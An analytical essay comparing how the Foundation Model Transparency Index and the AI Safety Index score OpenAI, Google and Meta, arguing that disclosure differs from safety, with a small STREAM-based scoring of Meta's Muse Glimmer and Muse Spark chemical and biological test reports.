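| Subject | OpenAI o3 | Google Gemini 2.5 | Meta Llama 4 |
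|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition, data properties and compute (26 indicators) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Risks and model safeguards (10 indicators) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Total (36 indicators) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three models score 8 out of 36, although OpenAI disclosed far more about risks and safeguards than Meta did. Meta made up the difference with information about training data and compute. If the two subjects counted equally, the scores would be:

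OpenAI: (1/26 + 7/10) / 2 ≈ 37%

Google: (5/26 + 3/10) / 2 ≈ 25%

Meta: (7/26 + 1/10) / 2 ≈ 18%

The original weighting is reasonable because the index measures transparency in general. Information about training data matters for copyright, and information about compute helps people estimate a model's environmental impact. But someone who wants to know whether a model could help with an attack would learn little from either, and should look at the risk scores separately.

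Some indicators also favour open releases directly. A developer gets a point for publishing the weights, and anyone who downloads them can see the model's size and architecture. Llama 4 met three of the four indicators for basic information about the model, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 met none. All 13 companies got the point for publishing their terms of use, so that indicator does not favour open releases.

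Other indicators suit closed models better. A company that runs its own service can report how people use its model and how it enforces its rules, while the developer of an open model often can't see this. The index partly allows for this by giving credit to developers who say they lack the information and name who has it. Meta still met at most 12 of the 36 indicators on distribution and use.

Across all 13 companies, those with open flagship models averaged about 50 points and those with closed ones about 35. The totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba in this calculation come from the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Much of the difference comes from IBM, which scored 95, and without it the average for open flagships falls to about 39. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is associated with transparency but does not guarantee it.

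Meta's history supports this. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, it ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025, and its flagship model was open both times. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same.

The AI Safety Index, by contrast, may favor closed models. One of its indicators is whether a company stops people from using fine-tuning to disable a model's safeguards, which is very difficult once the weights are public. Four developers known for open models (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) took four of the bottom five places. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

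Mistral has a point about fine-tuning, but openness doesn't explain most of the index's criticisms. For example, the institute advises all four developers to publish a full safety framework, which a developer can do while also releasing its weights.

### Disclosure is not the same as safety

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the transparency index measures what a company discloses, so a good model can come with little disclosure and a poor one with a lot. The index doesn't measure safety either. IBM's score of 95 for Granite 3.3 shows that IBM explained the model unusually well, not that Granite is safer than o3.

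A longer report doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. Meta's long report on Muse Spark, for example, describes a model that Meta rated "high risk" before safeguards. The smile detector in the original model card paper had a very short card, which didn't need to cover biological attacks because a smile detector can't help anyone carry one out. A long report can even lower readers' confidence in a model, because it gives them more chances to find problems.

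Good disclosure still helps safety because it lets outsiders spot a weak test or a doubtful conclusion, and a company that expects this may test more carefully. In the transparency index, only four of the 13 companies, including OpenAI but not Google or Meta, tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Twelve companies published capability results. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

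The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring safety because it includes safety benchmarks and how companies handle real incidents, but it also covers military contracts and whistleblower protection. Two of its ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. A company could reasonably disagree with that call and still publish excellent safety reports. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the grades to compare how vendors govern themselves, not to rank their products.

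The overall grade is also slow to reflect better testing. It is the average of six areas, so if a company's risk assessment improved by a full letter, from C to B, its overall score would rise by only

1 / 6 ≈ 0.17

on a scale where an A is worth 4.

Meta got a D+ for risk assessment even though its long report on Muse Spark was already public. The grade also covers outside testing, bug bounties and controlled studies of how much a model helps people cause harm.

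### One model per company

The transparency index bases each company's score on its flagship model as of May 2025. The scores therefore don't cover Google's Gemma, nor do they cover OpenAI's gpt-oss, released three months later, or Meta's Muse models, which also came out after that date. OpenAI's score is for a closed model and Meta's is for an open one, so any difference between them could come from the companies' general habits, the models' abilities or the way the companies released them. Wan and colleagues warn that several companies release other models differently from their flagships.

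The AI Safety Index is more recent but has the same limitation. Its risk assessment area covers "current flagship models", and its evidence predates both Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. Gemma 4 was already available, but a detailed biology report on it would not have counted as evidence about Google's flagship. OpenAI's risk assessment grade might have been the same even if it had released gpt-oss without any dangerous-capability results.

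*What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations, evaluation results and environmental impact. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate link with higher download rates.

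These findings suggest that Gemma 4's card, which describes the model fully but reports few safety results, is fairly typical. But Hugging Face mainly hosts models that people can download, so the study can't show whether closed models have better documents. The study also counts whole sections, and an evaluation section can be complete without any test for severe risks.

A study of the gap between open and closed models would need to compare pairs released by the same company at about the same time, using the same questions for both and allowing for differences in capability.

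### A small test with Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Under it, a report should explain, among other things, why a test is relevant to a real threat, how the developer built and ran it, what the results were, and how they led to a conclusion. Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a report contains enough detail. Because it is not a ranking, it has no fixed panel of judges or procedure for companies to appeal.

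The table scores the chemical and biological parts of Meta's documents on five simplified questions based on STREAM. A document gets one point for each question it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The scores are our own judgment, not an official STREAM assessment. A full assessment would use many more criteria, including some on human comparison scores and statistical uncertainty.

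The Glimmer card refers readers to the Muse Spark report for a detailed description of the tests and methods. The third column credits Glimmer for what readers can learn from that report, and the last column does not.

| Question | Muse Spark report | Glimmer card with the reference | Glimmer card alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Meta explain how the tests relate to possible attacks? | Met | Met | Partly met |
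| Does Meta describe the tests in detail? | Met | Met | Not met |
| Does Meta say which version and settings it tested, and whether refusals could affect the scores? | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Does Meta give scores for both the science tests and the bottleneck tests? | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Does Meta give a conclusion and explain it? | Met | Met | Met |
| **Score out of 5** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

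The reference to the Muse Spark report raises Glimmer's mark on three of the five questions, and without it the score falls by half. For instance, a reader who doesn't open the Muse Spark report can't tell what MBCT and HPCT measure. Meta spends about twelve pages of that report on its capability tests in this area, and we gave it credit for the tests as a whole instead of marking each one separately.

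The question about settings is the hardest to score. In the Muse Spark report, Meta states that it ran the capability tests on the model as it was, in its thinking mode. This disclosure earns full credit, whether or not that was the best version to test. Glimmer has four reasoning levels and comes in full-precision and compressed versions, but its card doesn't specify which reasoning level or version Meta used for the chemical and biological tests.

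Such settings can change the scores. Elsewhere in the card, Meta warns developers that Glimmer reasons at length and gives no answer if it runs out of space, which an evaluation may count as a wrong answer. Meta presumably avoided this problem in its own tests. But a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the model had enough space to finish, so the limit would be worth stating.

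Giving credit for the reference is reasonable because Meta ran tests on Glimmer that it had already described for Muse Spark, and copying twelve pages into a short card would help few readers. However, the Muse Spark report can't establish how Meta tested Glimmer or supply the missing scores. A sensible compromise is to accept the reference for the first two questions, which concern the tests themselves, but not for the settings. Glimmer would then score 3.5.

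Another reader could give different marks, and with only five questions, one changed mark can move the total by up to a fifth. Wan and colleagues had two people score every indicator, and the two initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores. The difference between 4 and 5 here is too small to mean much, but the card clearly lacks Glimmer's bottleneck scores and the settings Meta used. Both would fit in a short table, and adding them would raise the card's own score from 2 to 3.5 without a longer report or new tests.
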